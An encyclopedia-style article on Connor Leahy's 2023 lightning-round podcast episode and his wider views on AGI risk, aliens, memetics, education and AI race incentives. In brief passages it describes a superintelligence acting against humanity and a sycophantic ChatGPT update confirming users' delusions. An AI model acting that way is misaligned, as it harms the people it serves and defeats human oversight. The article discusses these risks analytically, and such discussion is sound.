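# Connor Leahy on Aliens, Ethics, Economics, Memetics and Education (Future of Life Institute Podcast, 2023)

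## The episode, its speakers and the question about aliens

*Connor Leahy on Aliens, Ethics, Economics, Memetics, and Education* is a 65-minute podcast episode that the Future of Life Institute released on 2 February 2023. In what the show calls a lightning round, host Gus Docker asks Connor Leahy, then chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, quick questions on subjects that need not be related. Memetics is the study of how ideas spread. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. It makes grants, runs educational programmes and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and the European Union.

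In this period, Docker often gave a guest three weekly episodes, the last of them a lightning round. The Future of Life Institute's episode list shows this pattern for Leahy and two other researchers, Anders Sandberg and Neel Nanda. Leahy's run began on 19 January with *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023). *Connor Leahy on AI Safety and Why the World is Fragile* (2023) followed a week later and covered topics including whether anyone can slow AI development and how governments should regulate it. Leahy returned on 13 April to discuss GPT-4 and Conjecture's research plan, and on 20 April for *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research*. The last of the set, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), came out on 22 November 2024.

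The institute's page for the lightning round has "Coming soon" in place of a transcript, and searches found none elsewhere. The descriptions of Leahy's views here therefore come from the official transcript of the 19 January episode and from other interviews, each named where it is used.

Leahy came to AI safety by building language models. He co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that trained large models and gave them away. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038* describes him as a principal there, with a day job at the German AI company Aleph Alpha. By the time of the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, he had founded Conjecture, which Docker introduced as a new organisation doing research on "scalable AI alignment". Leahy ran the company until 2026, according to the Modern CTO Podcast, which interviewed him that year. The podcast also referred its audience to ControlAI,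 a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

### What Leahy is afraid of

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can do on a computer. Leahy told Docker on 19 January that the term is basically a marketing term, and then gave two definitions of his own. The stricter one is AI that has whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack. His example was AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Under this definition, an AGI need not be as good at proteins as AlphaFold, but it would invent AlphaFold when it met the protein problem. The looser definition is AI that can learn any task to human level with a reasonable amount of computing and effort. Leahy liked to argue that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already met this definition, since most office work can be treated as turning one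 string of text into another. He said he had retreated to the strict version because people complained about the loose one.

Saying that AGI is near is a modest claim under the loose definition but a very strong one under the strict definition, which is the one his forecasts in that interview concern.

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025), Leahy described aligned systems as "wise" and "kind" towards humanity, which is a much higher standard than obedience.

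Leahy insists that his argument for danger should be short. On 19 January he retold it as a conversation with his mother, who agreed at each step. He argued that intelligence is very important because it lets people solve problems that chimpanzees can't. Computers can probably be taught to be intelligent, and then to be much more intelligent than people, at which point they will do things nobody foresaw. Nobody knows how to control such systems, so bad things may happen. The argument gets its force from the comparison with chimpanzees, which are clever animals and far better than humans at some tests of short-term memory, but whose fate now depends on human decisions. Leahy thinks the difference is partly brain size and partly the human ability to pass on ideas. Human brain size is already at a hard limit, because a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal. Docker remarked that an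 AI has no such limit, and Leahy agreed. By 2025 he had reduced the argument to asking who would win if a more intelligent species wanted our resources, and he answered, "I expect the more intelligent one wins."

The argument depends mostly on two of these steps. The question about the rival species stipulates that it "wanted our resources", so the answer settles who would win a conflict but not whether there would be one. That depends on the claim that nobody knows how to control such systems, which is an engineering matter, and a layperson's agreement is no evidence either way. Leahy would probably answer that expert disagreement is no better. He said in the same interview that highly intelligent people are often just better at finding reasons for what they already want to believe, and that researchers who have made technological progress part of their identity resist the argument for that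 reason. This may well be true of some of them, but it can only help explain their mistake once something else has shown that they are wrong.

### Aliens

Searches found no published text recording what Leahy said about aliens in the lightning round. Docker had devoted a whole episode of the podcast to the subject three months earlier. In *Robin Hanson on Grabby Aliens and When Humanity Will Meet Them*, released on 17 November 2022, the economist Robin Hanson presented a theory about where aliens are and when humans will meet them.

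The theory starts from the Fermi paradox. As Aaronson explains in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, astronomers now know that organic molecules and planets at a habitable distance from their stars are common. Civilizations have also had billions of years to arise, yet more than 60 years of searching have produced no undisputed sign of one. Hanson also asks why humans appeared so early, given that the universe is 13.8 billion years old and the smallest stars will burn for trillions of years.

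How surprising that is depends on how life gets from chemistry to civilisation. Suppose it has to pass through *n* "hard steps" in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that all of them have happened by time *t* grows roughly as *t* to the power *n*. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. So nearly all civilisations should appear late, on planets around small, long-lived stars, but humanity appeared early, around a fairly short-lived one.

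Hanson's explanation is that new civilisations face a deadline. Some civilisations stay quiet. Others, the loud or "grabby" ones, spread very fast, visibly change the space they occupy, and stop any new civilisation from arising inside it. If they are filling the universe, any civilisation that wonders why it appeared when it did must have arisen before the space around it was taken. Hanson wrote *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* with Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson. Moore (2022), in a review with the same title, called the paper a significant advance on the Fermi paradox.

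The model in the paper has three parameters, and each is tied to something people can observe:

- The power *n*, the number of hard steps, which the authors estimate from the timing of the major events in the history of life on Earth.
- A constant that sets how often loud civilisations appear. The authors get it by assuming that humanity's date is a typical one among the dates at which such civilisations are born.
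- The speed of expansion. This comes from the empty sky.

The third requires a little geometry. If a civilisation a billion light years away starts expanding towards Earth at half the speed of light, its first light reaches Earth after a billion years and its front after two billion, so it would be visible by telescope for a billion years before it arrived. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, it would be visible for only about 110 million years. (Both figures ignore the expansion of the universe.) Slowly expanding civilisations would therefore fill a good part of many skies. We see none in ours, so they probably expand fast. Aaronson's title makes the same point.

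The paper estimates that loud civilisations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the volume of the universe, and that humanity's descendants, if they also expand, would meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. In the *Robin Hanson* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hanson described this as a history in which the universe starts empty, primitive things like us appear, and some of them expand over a few billion years until they meet.

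The obvious alternative is that nobody else is out there, and Docker's chapter list shows that he raised it with Hanson. The best case for it comes from another podcast guest, Anders Sandberg, who was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote "Dissolving the Fermi paradox" (2018) with Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, one of several papers on the subject listed in the University of Oxford's *Dr Anders Sandberg*. They object that people estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying factors (the share of stars with planets, the chance that life begins, and so on) using a single best guess for each, when the uncertainty in some of them spans many powers of ten.

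A toy example in the paper shows how much this matters. It assumes a galaxy of 100 billion stars and nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its average, 0.1, the galaxy should hold about 100 civilisations, and an empty one would be extremely unlikely. If the factors are instead drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time. The average number of civilisations is still high because a few draws give enormous numbers, but an empty sky would not be surprising enough to need a special explanation.

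Hanson's side can reasonably reply that rarity explains the silence but not why humans appeared so early. Even if humans are the only civilisation for billions of light years, nothing stops others from arising in a trillion years' time, so it is still odd to be this early. The reply assumes that long-lived small stars can host advanced life. They may not be able to, because many of them flare violently and their planets have to orbit very close in. In the paper's tests, humans stop looking early only in the narrow case where there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than about 50 billion years.

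The second parameter looks weaker because it treats humanity as typical of civilisations of its kind, and humanity is the only example we have. A reader who rejects this reasoning can still accept the picture of fast-expanding civilisations that arrive soon after their light does, but has very little reason to trust the figure of 200 million years.

Docker also asked Sandberg and Nanda about aliens. In *Anders Sandberg on the Value of the Future* (2022), the question shared roughly the last seven minutes with mind uploading, interstellar travel and cryonics. Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher who by then was independent, had about 45 seconds for it in *Neel Nanda on Math, Tech Progress, Aging, Living up to Our Values*, the lightning round of 23 February 2023. Neither page has a transcript, and neither answer has surfaced in print. Leahy's answer is missing too, so the three men's views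 can be compared only through what they said elsewhere. Sandberg's 2018 paper suggests he would have given a fair chance to an empty universe. Nanda's only related remark is about AI. In *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks*, two weeks before the lightning round, Docker asked whether the AI models he takes apart feel alien to him. Nanda thought the word suggested something unknowable. He said the networks are weird but make sense once you know the constraints they work under. He had found one that did clock arithmetic by treating numbers as rotations of a circle, which is valid mathematics but not a method a schoolchild would use.

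In the 19 January interview, Leahy uses aliens who are cleverer than us to show what humans fail to understand. One looks at a peacock and cannot believe that evolution made it. Another has an absurdly high IQ and takes as much money out of the stock market as it likes. The most interesting example involves GPT-3. Leahy had just given Docker what he called his joke timeline for AGI: 30 percent within four or five years, 50 percent by 2030 or 2035, 99 percent by 2100, and 1 percent that it had already happened without anyone noticing. He used the aliens to explain that last 1 percent. Because they have a good theory of intelligence, they see at once which part of GPT-3 humans put together wrongly, fix it, and have an AGI. Leahy put the chance of this at 1 percent or less and said he could not rule it out. The scenario is not evidence about GPT-3, but it shows how he thinks about the risk.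 In his view, the hardware and most of the software already exist, two to five ideas are missing, and nobody has a theory that would tell them how close they are.

He also mentioned a joke that he and his friends make whenever a sensible idea fails to catch on. The joke is that a sane society would already have built AGI and killed itself, so the only people left to notice anything live in an insane one. Like Hanson's reasoning, it draws a conclusion about the world from the fact that someone is around to ask the question. Leahy told Docker not to take it seriously, and on his own premises the joke would not explain the empty sky, because a superintelligence that destroys its makers for their resources would still exist afterwards and presumably still want resources. In Hanson's model, the superintelligence would count as another loud civilisation, and others would eventually see it coming.

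## How ideas spread and how people learn

A meme is an idea, habit or skill that passes from person to person by imitation or teaching. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), shortening a Greek root for "something imitated" so that it would sound like "gene". His examples included tunes, catchphrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. People later came to use the word mainly for internet jokes.

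Memetics grew out of Dawkins's point that natural selection can happen without DNA. It happens wherever things make copies, the copies vary a little, and some variants leave more copies than others. A catchy tune leaves more copies than a dull one, though it may still be a bad tune. A belief can likewise spread widely without being true or helping the people who hold it.

### What memes do, in Leahy's account

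In the Future of Life Institute interview of 19 January 2023, Docker asked what separates humans from chimpanzees, and Leahy answered that humans have memes. He said that if he had to name the niche humans evolved for, it would be "memetic hosts". In his account, a large brain comes first because it supplies the hardware. Speech comes next, and it needs unusually fine breath control (speakers constantly hold their breath for a split second, which most animals can't do). Chimpanzees have calls but no grammar, and their bands meet each other with violence, so ideas have few ways to spread from one band to another.

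This let humans adapt faster, because a new gene takes at least a generation to test, while a person can try several ideas in a week and drop the bad ones. Leahy imagines meeting a Stone Age ancestor with much the same body and brain as his own. The two would differ almost entirely in what they had learned, so the ancestor could teach him to hunt and he could teach the ancestor mathematics.

Knowledge also stops depending on any one person. Leahy thinks human groups get around the limit on skull size, because several brains roughly connected by talk work a little like one larger brain. Chimpanzees don't get this benefit, he said, because larger groups of them start fighting. He called Wikipedia one of humanity's crowning achievements, and it fits his account well, since each contributor knows only a small part of what it contains.

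On this view, an AI is the next step because it consists entirely of memes. Even its "body", the design of its network, is a set of files that it could in principle rewrite. Docker suggested that training on centuries of human writing would let an AI catch up with humans quickly, and Leahy agreed. He also agreed that an AI would not need a tribe, because it has no skull to limit its size. In 2025, he added on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification that a hundred thousand other copies of an AI can immediately have whatever one copy learns.

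The first part of this has held up well. In 2026, on Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, Leahy recalled his shock in 2019 at GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Nobody had told it what a dog or a poem was, but it had learned a good deal about both from a large amount of text. Catching up with people this way doesn't mean an AI will overtake them. People learned which of their ideas were good partly by testing them in the world, and Hagens objected that somebody still has to go out and measure the plankton. Leahy granted this for some sciences but not for software, where an AI can run the experiments itself, and AI research is largely software.

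Some human traits may not be memes. Leahy told Hagens that most people are reluctant to hurt others because of evolved emotions, and that intelligence alone would not produce this reluctance. If he is right, an AI could read every book on ethics and understand kindness without becoming kind.

He also thinks prehistory contains a precedent for sudden progress. He told Docker that anatomically modern humans made hand axes for some 70,000 years and did little else, until one group, perhaps a single tribe in East Africa, began producing art and new tools. Skeletons from before and after look the same, so he suspects that an idea spread rather than a gene. He likened the change to a "foom", slang for a sudden explosion in an AI's intelligence.

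Leahy called this wild speculation, and the archaeological evidence counts against it. Hand axes are more than a million years older than modern humans, and other kinds of human were already making wooden spears. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in 2000 that the supposedly sudden innovations appeared in Africa one at a time, over tens of thousands of years. Human behaviour did change enormously while the skeleton hardly changed, which is enough to support his point about memes. But the Stone Age is poor evidence for his expectation that AI will advance in jumps, because that also requires the change to have been sudden.

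### Children, chimpanzees and a puzzle box

Leahy credits both bigger brains and the passing on of ideas, and one large experiment helps distinguish their effects. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, reasoned that if humans simply have more general intelligence, children too young for school should beat apes at everything. If humans instead have a special talent for learning from each other, these children should do about as well as apes on physical problems and much better on social ones.

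The researchers gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees at African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick as a tool. The social tasks involved following someone's gaze, working out what a person was trying to do, or learning a solution by watching. *Higher social skills are distinctly human* describes one social task in which food was placed inside a tube. Apes bit the tube and tried to break it, while children copied what the experimenter had done.

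Children and chimpanzees each got about 68 percent of the physical trials right, and orangutans about 59 percent. On the social trials, the children scored about 74 percent and the two ape species between 33 and 36 percent. Chimpanzees beat the children at adding quantities and at using the stick.

This supports the "memetic host" half of Leahy's claim but fits poorly with the other half. A human brain is about three times the size of an ape's, yet it gave the children no overall advantage on physical problems. Leahy could reply that the extra capacity becomes useful later, once there is a lot of learned material to store. Herrmann and colleagues have a similar view: early social skill lets a child absorb a culture, and the culture supplies most of the rest. That differs from the idea that a human brain relates to a chimpanzee's as GPT-4 does to GPT-3, with little besides more parameters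 (the adjustable numbers in a network) to distinguish them.

The social gap is probably somewhat inflated. A human ran every test, so only the apes had to interpret the behaviour of another species. The children also had a parent in the room. The sanctuary apes had grown up around human carers, which reduces their disadvantage but does not remove it.

Test results from monkeys make the brain-size half of Leahy's claim look even weaker. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which performed broadly like the apes despite having much smaller brains. Either brain size matters less than Leahy supposes or the tests are too coarse to detect its effect, and it is hard to tell which from 18 animals.

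Leahy also told Docker that people have tried to teach chimpanzees things like mathematics as one would teach a human, and that it can't be done. Chimpanzees do learn difficult things from one another, though. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues describe a box they set up at a sanctuary in Zambia. It released peanuts if an animal fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a spring-loaded drawer, held it open and put the ball inside. In three months, none of 66 chimpanzees solved it. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and within two months 14 others had learned the skill. One of them, Rachel, needed to see it done nine times, while another chimpanzee, Maggie, watched 289 successes and never learned it.

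So chimpanzees can pass on a skill that they fail to invent alone, but they seem to lack the habit of improving on it. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees were taught a laborious way of getting a food token out of a box and then watched a trained chimpanzee use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched while the old way still worked, but most did once the experimenters had made it much worse. Leahy could better defend the claim that chimpanzee culture rarely builds on itself than the claim that nobody can teach a chimpanzee. By 2025 he was more careful, and told Hagens that nobody knows what the crucial difference is.

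### Antimemes, and why a true warning may not travel

If ideas spread for reasons other than truth, some true ideas should spread badly. Leahy uses "antimeme" for an idea that by its nature resists being known or remembered. He said in a 2022 interview that there is nothing supernatural about antimemes and that most are just very boring. The rules of a pension scheme would be an example, because they matter a great deal to the people who read them but are quickly forgotten. He also counts unflattering truths about oneself as antimemes, because people protect their egos. Stating such truths bluntly doesn't work, so people use fables and stories to convey them.

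The concept of an antimeme is easy to abuse, because anyone whose idea has failed can call it one. Listeners' behavior helps show whether the label fits. People who think an idea is false will usually say why, whereas people who hear an antimeme nod or answer a slightly different claim, then carry on the next day as if they had never heard it.

Even if the warning about AI is true, an aide in the US Congress probably hasn't heard it. Leahy said in 2026 that over 90 percent of the people he meets there have heard of superintelligence once at most. A former member told him that the handbook for new members allowed 25 minutes a week for reading and learning. People have little trouble understanding the warning once they hear it, since he estimates that more than 80 percent leave a single half-hour meeting alarmed.

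She then has to keep the warning in mind through a week when nothing reminds her of it, and repeat it to colleagues who may think her odd. Political consultants in London told ControlAI, the campaign group Leahy works with, that its message sounded crazy and that no politician would sign up. The warning also competes with more exciting claims about AI. A farmer Hagens knows wished she had spare money to invest because she thought AI was going to make everyone very rich.

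A simple example shows how this affects the spread, using invented numbers except for Leahy's 80 percent. Suppose one in three convinced people raises the subject again, each of them explains it to two others, and 80 percent of those listeners are convinced. Each convinced person then produces 1/3 × 2 × 0.8, or about 0.53, new ones. Starting from 100 convinced aides, the chain dies out at about 214 people, so the warning needs more meetings to spread further even though it convinces most people who hear it. If half of the convinced people raised it, with three people each, the figure would be 1.2 and the warning would keep spreading without further meetings.

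Leahy's figures count against the antimeme as the main explanation, at least for politicians. People can't resist an idea they have never heard, and Leahy himself says the politicians don't disagree and just weren't told. (The figures are also his own impressions of people who had agreed to see him, some of whom were presumably being polite.) Ego is a more likely obstacle among AI researchers, whose careers are at stake. Religions and film studios have spread the idea of the end of the world with great success. The dull details, such as which bill to pass and whom to call, are harder to spread, and Leahy admits they are unglamorous next to building a "silicon god".

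### Ideas as diseases

Other ideas spread far too well. On Modern CTO in 2026, Leahy compared harmful ideas to infections, using anorexia in South Korea as an example. He said that hospitals there saw practically no cases until American psychiatrists ran a campaign in the 1980s and 1990s to warn doctors and children about the illness, and that patients then began to arrive.

The well-known example is anorexia in Hong Kong. The psychiatrist Sing Lee had found it rare there, and many of the patients he did see had no fear of getting fat. After a schoolgirl collapsed and died in the street in 1994, newspapers used Western accounts of the illness to explain her death. Lee then saw many more patients, and more of them said they were afraid of being fat. Leahy argues that doctors could not have overlooked earlier cases, because people who are starving end up in hospital. But doctors could have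 recorded those cases as something else, and Hong Kong was changing in many other ways at the time. The Western idea of anorexia very probably shaped how people fell ill, but it is much less certain how many people it made ill.

In Leahy's account, a well-meant warning did the damage, which should worry anyone whose work involves warning the public. He takes the problem seriously, and told Docker in 2023 that if he had a reliable measure of progress towards AGI, he probably shouldn't share it, because it would show developers which way to go. A public warning has a milder form of the same problem, because telling people "this will soon be the most powerful technology ever" also gives them a reason to build it.

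Chatbots may be making delusions worse by confirming beliefs that friends and family would usually refuse to confirm. Leahy told Hagens that when an update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, he began to get about ten times as many emails from people who seemed delusional, with screenshots of the chatbot telling them they were right. This evidence comes from only one person's emails, but the mechanism is plausible.

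The comparison between ideas and viruses breaks down when people have to decide which ideas are harmful. A virus harms people whatever they think of it, but the harm an idea does depends on whether it is true and what people do with it, and people disagree about both. Leahy said, at least half joking, that he knew people who had read the *Communist Manifesto* and gone permanently insane. Treating disagreement as an infection can make it seem less necessary to answer the other side's arguments.

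### Does memetics hold together?

Leahy told Docker that a better society would already have a science of memetics, among others. An academic field of memetics existed in the 1990s, but Leahy said in 2026 that it dissolved because its members couldn't agree on what a meme is. Bruce Edmonds was harsher in 2005, writing in the last volume of the *Journal of Memetics* that the analogy with genes had explained almost nothing that people couldn't explain without it.

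The first problem is that memes have no clear unit. Biologists can point to a stretch of DNA, but the puzzle-box trick could be one meme or five, and no measurement would settle which. The second problem is inaccurate copying. Suppose a technique has a right and a wrong version, everyone starts with the right one, and each learner copies a single teacher but switches versions by mistake 20 percent of the time. After five generations, only 54 percent have the right version, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. With copying that inaccurate, selection could not work.

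Researchers in cultural evolution, who study the same subject with models from population biology, answer that culture doesn't need exact copies or neat units, as Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd argued in 2002. Even if individuals copy badly, a population can be accurate when learners compare several teachers. In the example above, if each learner watches 11 teachers, still misreads each of them 20 percent of the time, and adopts whatever the majority seems to do, the right version stays with more than 98 percent of people indefinitely. Van Leeuwen and colleagues mention an experiment in which homing pigeons flew increasingly efficient routes as newcomers replaced old partners, without copying know-how in the strict sense.

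Most of what Leahy says holds up against this criticism, because he needs only the fact that human skills build up and change faster than genes do. Memetics doesn't let him predict which ideas will win or when an AI will make its next jump. The objection about copying is weakest for AI, the case he cares about most, because computers duplicate files exactly. The objection about units still applies in full, because a neural network's knowledge is spread across billions of numbers that, as Leahy himself says, nobody can read.

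### Education

Teaching is a deliberate way of spreading ideas. The Future of Life Institute lists education among the topics of the lightning round but has not published a transcript. In a 2025 interview, Hagens asked Leahy for advice for people between 15 and 25. Leahy told them to try many things, read widely, talk to a lot of people and make mistakes while others will still forgive them. He finds it endearing when 18-year-olds email him theories that make no sense, because at least they are trying. He also warned that AI tools make things up in subtle ways and make it easy to get lazy about thinking for oneself, and said he didn't know the right balance.

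By Leahy's own forecast, schools are too slow for better education to change how people handle AI. He gave two dates by which AGI had even odds of arriving, and a child who started school at five in 2023 will be 17 at the later one, 2035. He also doesn't think being clever stops people from believing what suits them, so more schooling of the usual kind would not obviously help.

That leaves adults who already hold power. By June 2025, ControlAI had briefed more than 80 British members of parliament, about one in eight, and 35 parliamentarians had backed its campaign. Briefing all 650 members for half an hour each would take one person 325 hours, or about eight working weeks, so informing a whole parliament is quite feasible. Leahy thinks this has to happen before any disaster, since a shock only helps a cause whose bills and supporters are ready. His model is the American civil rights movement,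 a slightly uncomfortable choice because, as he says, its preparation took decades.

Lawmakers can learn in half an hour that there is a danger, but nobody can yet teach anyone how to make a superintelligence safe. When Hagens asked what he would do with a magic wand, Leahy said he would summon a textbook from the future with the solutions to alignment, coordination and moral philosophy, written simply enough for him to understand. He thinks the most important thing is to buy time until those solutions exist.

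## Economic incentives, ethics and the control of AI

Gaining time would mean slowing the companies that build advanced AI, and each of them has a reason not to slow down first. This is a coordination problem, in which each party follows its own incentives and so helps cause a result that all of them would rather avoid.

Suppose two companies, A and B, are competing for profits worth 100. If both go slowly, they split the money and nothing goes wrong. If only one races, it takes 90 and leaves 10 for the other, but there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies' profits. If both race, they split the money again and the chance of disaster rises to 40 percent. The table shows each company's average profit in each case, using these invented numbers.

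| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A 50, B 50 | A 8, B 72 |
| **A races** | A 72, B 8 | A 30, B 30 |

Company A does better by racing whatever company B does. B is in the same position, so both race and expect 30 each, when they could have had 50 each by going slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A fine of more than 22 for racing would solve it, because each company would then do better by going slowly whatever the other did, and both would have reason to support the fine.

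The result depends on the size of the risk. If one company racing creates a chance of disaster above 44 percent, A does better to go slowly when B is slow. If A also counts the disaster as a loss of 100, for example because its staff don't want to die, the threshold falls to about 21 percent. Above the threshold, A would choose to go slowly if it could trust B to do the same, so the companies would mainly need a way to check on each other.

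Leahy says the real race is not a prisoner's dilemma. In the Future of Life Institute episode of November 2024, he argued that if China races to AGI everyone dies, and if America races too everyone dies slightly sooner. But he also said in that interview that every individual actor has an incentive to race. Both statements can be true if the incentive depends on what the companies believe. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent sees the payoffs in the table above, while Leahy thinks disaster is close to certain and sees nothing to gain.

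The incentive to race also depends on what actors believe the winner would gain. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and two colleagues, all from ControlAI or Conjecture, describes a "dominance doctrine", which predicts that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. Anyone who believes this will see coming second as terrible. *Against Racing to AGI*, co-written by Leonard Dung, argues that even self-interested powers should not race, because the case for racing underestimates the risks, overestimates the private benefits and neglects the alternatives.

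### Markets and the funding of safety research

Leahy gave his fullest account of markets in the Future of Life Institute episode of 26 January 2023. He described money as a way of assigning credit, in which society pays people who produce what it wants and the payment lets them do more. He called capitalism the most efficient system so far but said it has trouble with externalities, costs that fall on people outside a deal. The risk of an AI disaster is one such cost, because it falls on everybody and not only on the AI company and the customers who pay for its useful product.

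Leahy had used food as an example in The Jim Rutt Show's *Connor Leahy on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In the 19th century, people in effect built a system for feeding everyone and rewarded it for producing food they wanted to eat. It succeeded, but it also produced a lot of sugary food, because that sells well, and much of the Western world is now overweight without anyone having to intend it.

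Markets can also reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying is very safe, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash and courts make those airlines pay damages. But engineers and regulators learned to make aircraft safe by studying accidents, and Leahy thinks the first serious failure of a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to study it. If he is wrong, liability and inspection could bring to AI much of the safety they brought to aircraft.

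Leahy set up Conjecture as a for-profit company despite his doubts about markets. He told Docker that a startup was the most likely way to go from no money to a billion dollars quickly. A nonprofit might run out of money, he said, and a rich patron might go bankrupt, as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had done two months earlier. He would have preferred something like impact certificates, which are shares in the good a project does and rise in price as it does more. Docker doubted that anyone could measure the good accurately enough, and Leahy agreed that the scheme wouldn't work in society as it is.

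The bet on profit failed, and Leahy closed the company. In Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* (2025), an interview whose contents suggest it dates from mid-2026, he said he did so because there wasn't money for safety research. He also recalled that customers only asked how many workers they could fire if they bought the product. This is one founder's experience, and Conjecture may have had other problems, but his theory predicts that customers would pay for their own savings and not for other people's safety.

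Docker asked whether companies could bind themselves with windfall clauses, which are promises to share the profits of AGI widely. Leahy called them a "cute marketing stunt", though he thought some of the people behind them were sincere. A contract needs someone strong enough to enforce it, and he doubted that anyone could enforce one against the owner of an AGI. He compared it to holding a medieval king to a signed agreement.

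### Why the world has been fairly stable, and who could slow AI

Leahy thinks the world copes well with small and medium shocks and badly with very large ones. He counts Covid and the 2008 financial crisis as medium, and the Black Death as large. He thinks everyday life is stable partly because most people don't want to hurt others, and partly because the few who do are usually not very capable and many of them end up in prison.

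His example is the poisoning of Tylenol, an American painkiller, in 1982. Someone put cyanide into capsules in Chicago shops, seven people died, and copycats followed. The bottles had been easy to open for decades, but hardly anyone had thought of poisoning the contents.

AI could remove both protections at once. Leahy asked Docker to imagine a system no smarter than an average person, but one that has read every book, never tires, runs in many copies and has no qualms. A hostile group that owned it would have a large staff of loyal sociopaths. He said people from intelligence services tell him they would have no defence against it.

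Both of Leahy's stories about weak defences end with better ones, however. Manufacturers put seals on medicine bottles. One government's leaders had been meeting beside a large window, where any teenager with a drone and some dynamite could have attacked them, but the government later installed anti-drone equipment. AI can help defenders find such gaps too. Fixing gaps this way works well against attacks that come one at a time and leave people able to respond, but it doesn't address his main fear, a system that acts against everyone before they understand what is happening.

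In January 2023 Leahy doubted that governments could help. If the US government said "no more AGI, there would be none", he told Docker, but he didn't think it had the competence to do this well. The leading laboratories were fewer and easier to talk to. Governments could at least fund alignment research, which he estimated had about 200 full-time workers worldwide. He suggested $10 billion from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, and expected much of it to be wasted.

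He also said that China was too far behind to matter and wouldn't catch up, at least if AGI came soon. That claim has not held up well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that a freely downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A slowdown that covered only American companies would therefore gain little time.

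### Money or belief

Leahy's other account of the race has less to do with markets. The summary of Bankless' *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb with Connor Leahy* (2023) lists among its topics why the major players seem to have ideological rather than financial motives. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, in *The Compendium*, developed the idea, and in November 2024 he explained to Docker the five groups into which they sort the people who want AGI:

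- Utopists believe that they must build it first in order to create a wonderful world. He put Anthropic and many people at OpenAI here.
- Big technology companies want power.
- Accelerationists think that all new technology is good.
- Zealots want AI to replace humanity.
- Opportunists follow the money, and were in blockchain before.

Leahy said that utopists started the AI race and that big technology companies now pay for most of it. He considers the utopists more dangerous, because a perfect future can justify almost anything, whereas a company that wants power is at least predictable. In *TESCREAL*, Torres describes a separate argument, made with Timnit Gebru, that the race grew out of a cluster of movements including transhumanism and effective altruism.

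Plenty of evidence points to money as a motive for building AGI. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI is achieved when AI can generate $100 billion in profits. *Keep the Future Human* points out that researchers are no longer in charge, and that the companies openly want productivity for society and profit for themselves. A machine that can do any office job would also save employers a lot in wages, which is reason enough to build one even without utopian goals.

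The two accounts fit together if they explain different things. Belief explains why people founded AGI companies when there was little prospect of profit, and money explains why those companies can now afford enormous data centres. Belief also changes the payoffs, because a founder who expects utopia puts a huge value on winning, and one who trusts his own good intentions thinks the danger is smaller if he builds AGI first.

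They imply different policies, though. A fine of 22 stops a company that wants the profits in the table. If its founder values every outcome ten times as highly, the fine has to exceed 220, and someone who expects to end disease and poverty might pay almost anything. Taxes and liability would therefore work best on large technology companies, while stopping a determined believer would take an enforced prohibition. Leahy's low opinion of believers makes his later support for criminal law easier to understand.

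Leahy adds that the leaders of the AI race are a selected group, because people who worry enough about AI resign and are replaced by people who worry less. For the same reason, he gives no weight to an oil executive's doubts about climate change. But campaigns against AI also select their staff, and someone who thought superintelligence was probably fine would not be running ControlAI's American office, so the argument is a reason to trust both sides' assurances less.

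### Where values come from, and what builders owe

In January 2023 Leahy pointed out that human goals come with limits that people hardly notice. Someone who wants to be president doesn't normally consider murdering the current one. A system that only looks for the best way to reach a goal has no such limit unless someone adds one.

Developers usually steer a model by having people rate its answers and then adjusting it towards the ones they like. Leahy objects that this only nudges numbers in the network that nobody can interpret, so nobody can tell what preferences the model has learned. Conjecture found a small example of an unintended preference when it asked two versions of a GPT model for a random number. One spread its answers fairly evenly, but the other, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, put almost all the probability on two numbers. This preference is harmless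 and newer models don't have it, but Leahy worries that training may leave others that nobody has noticed.

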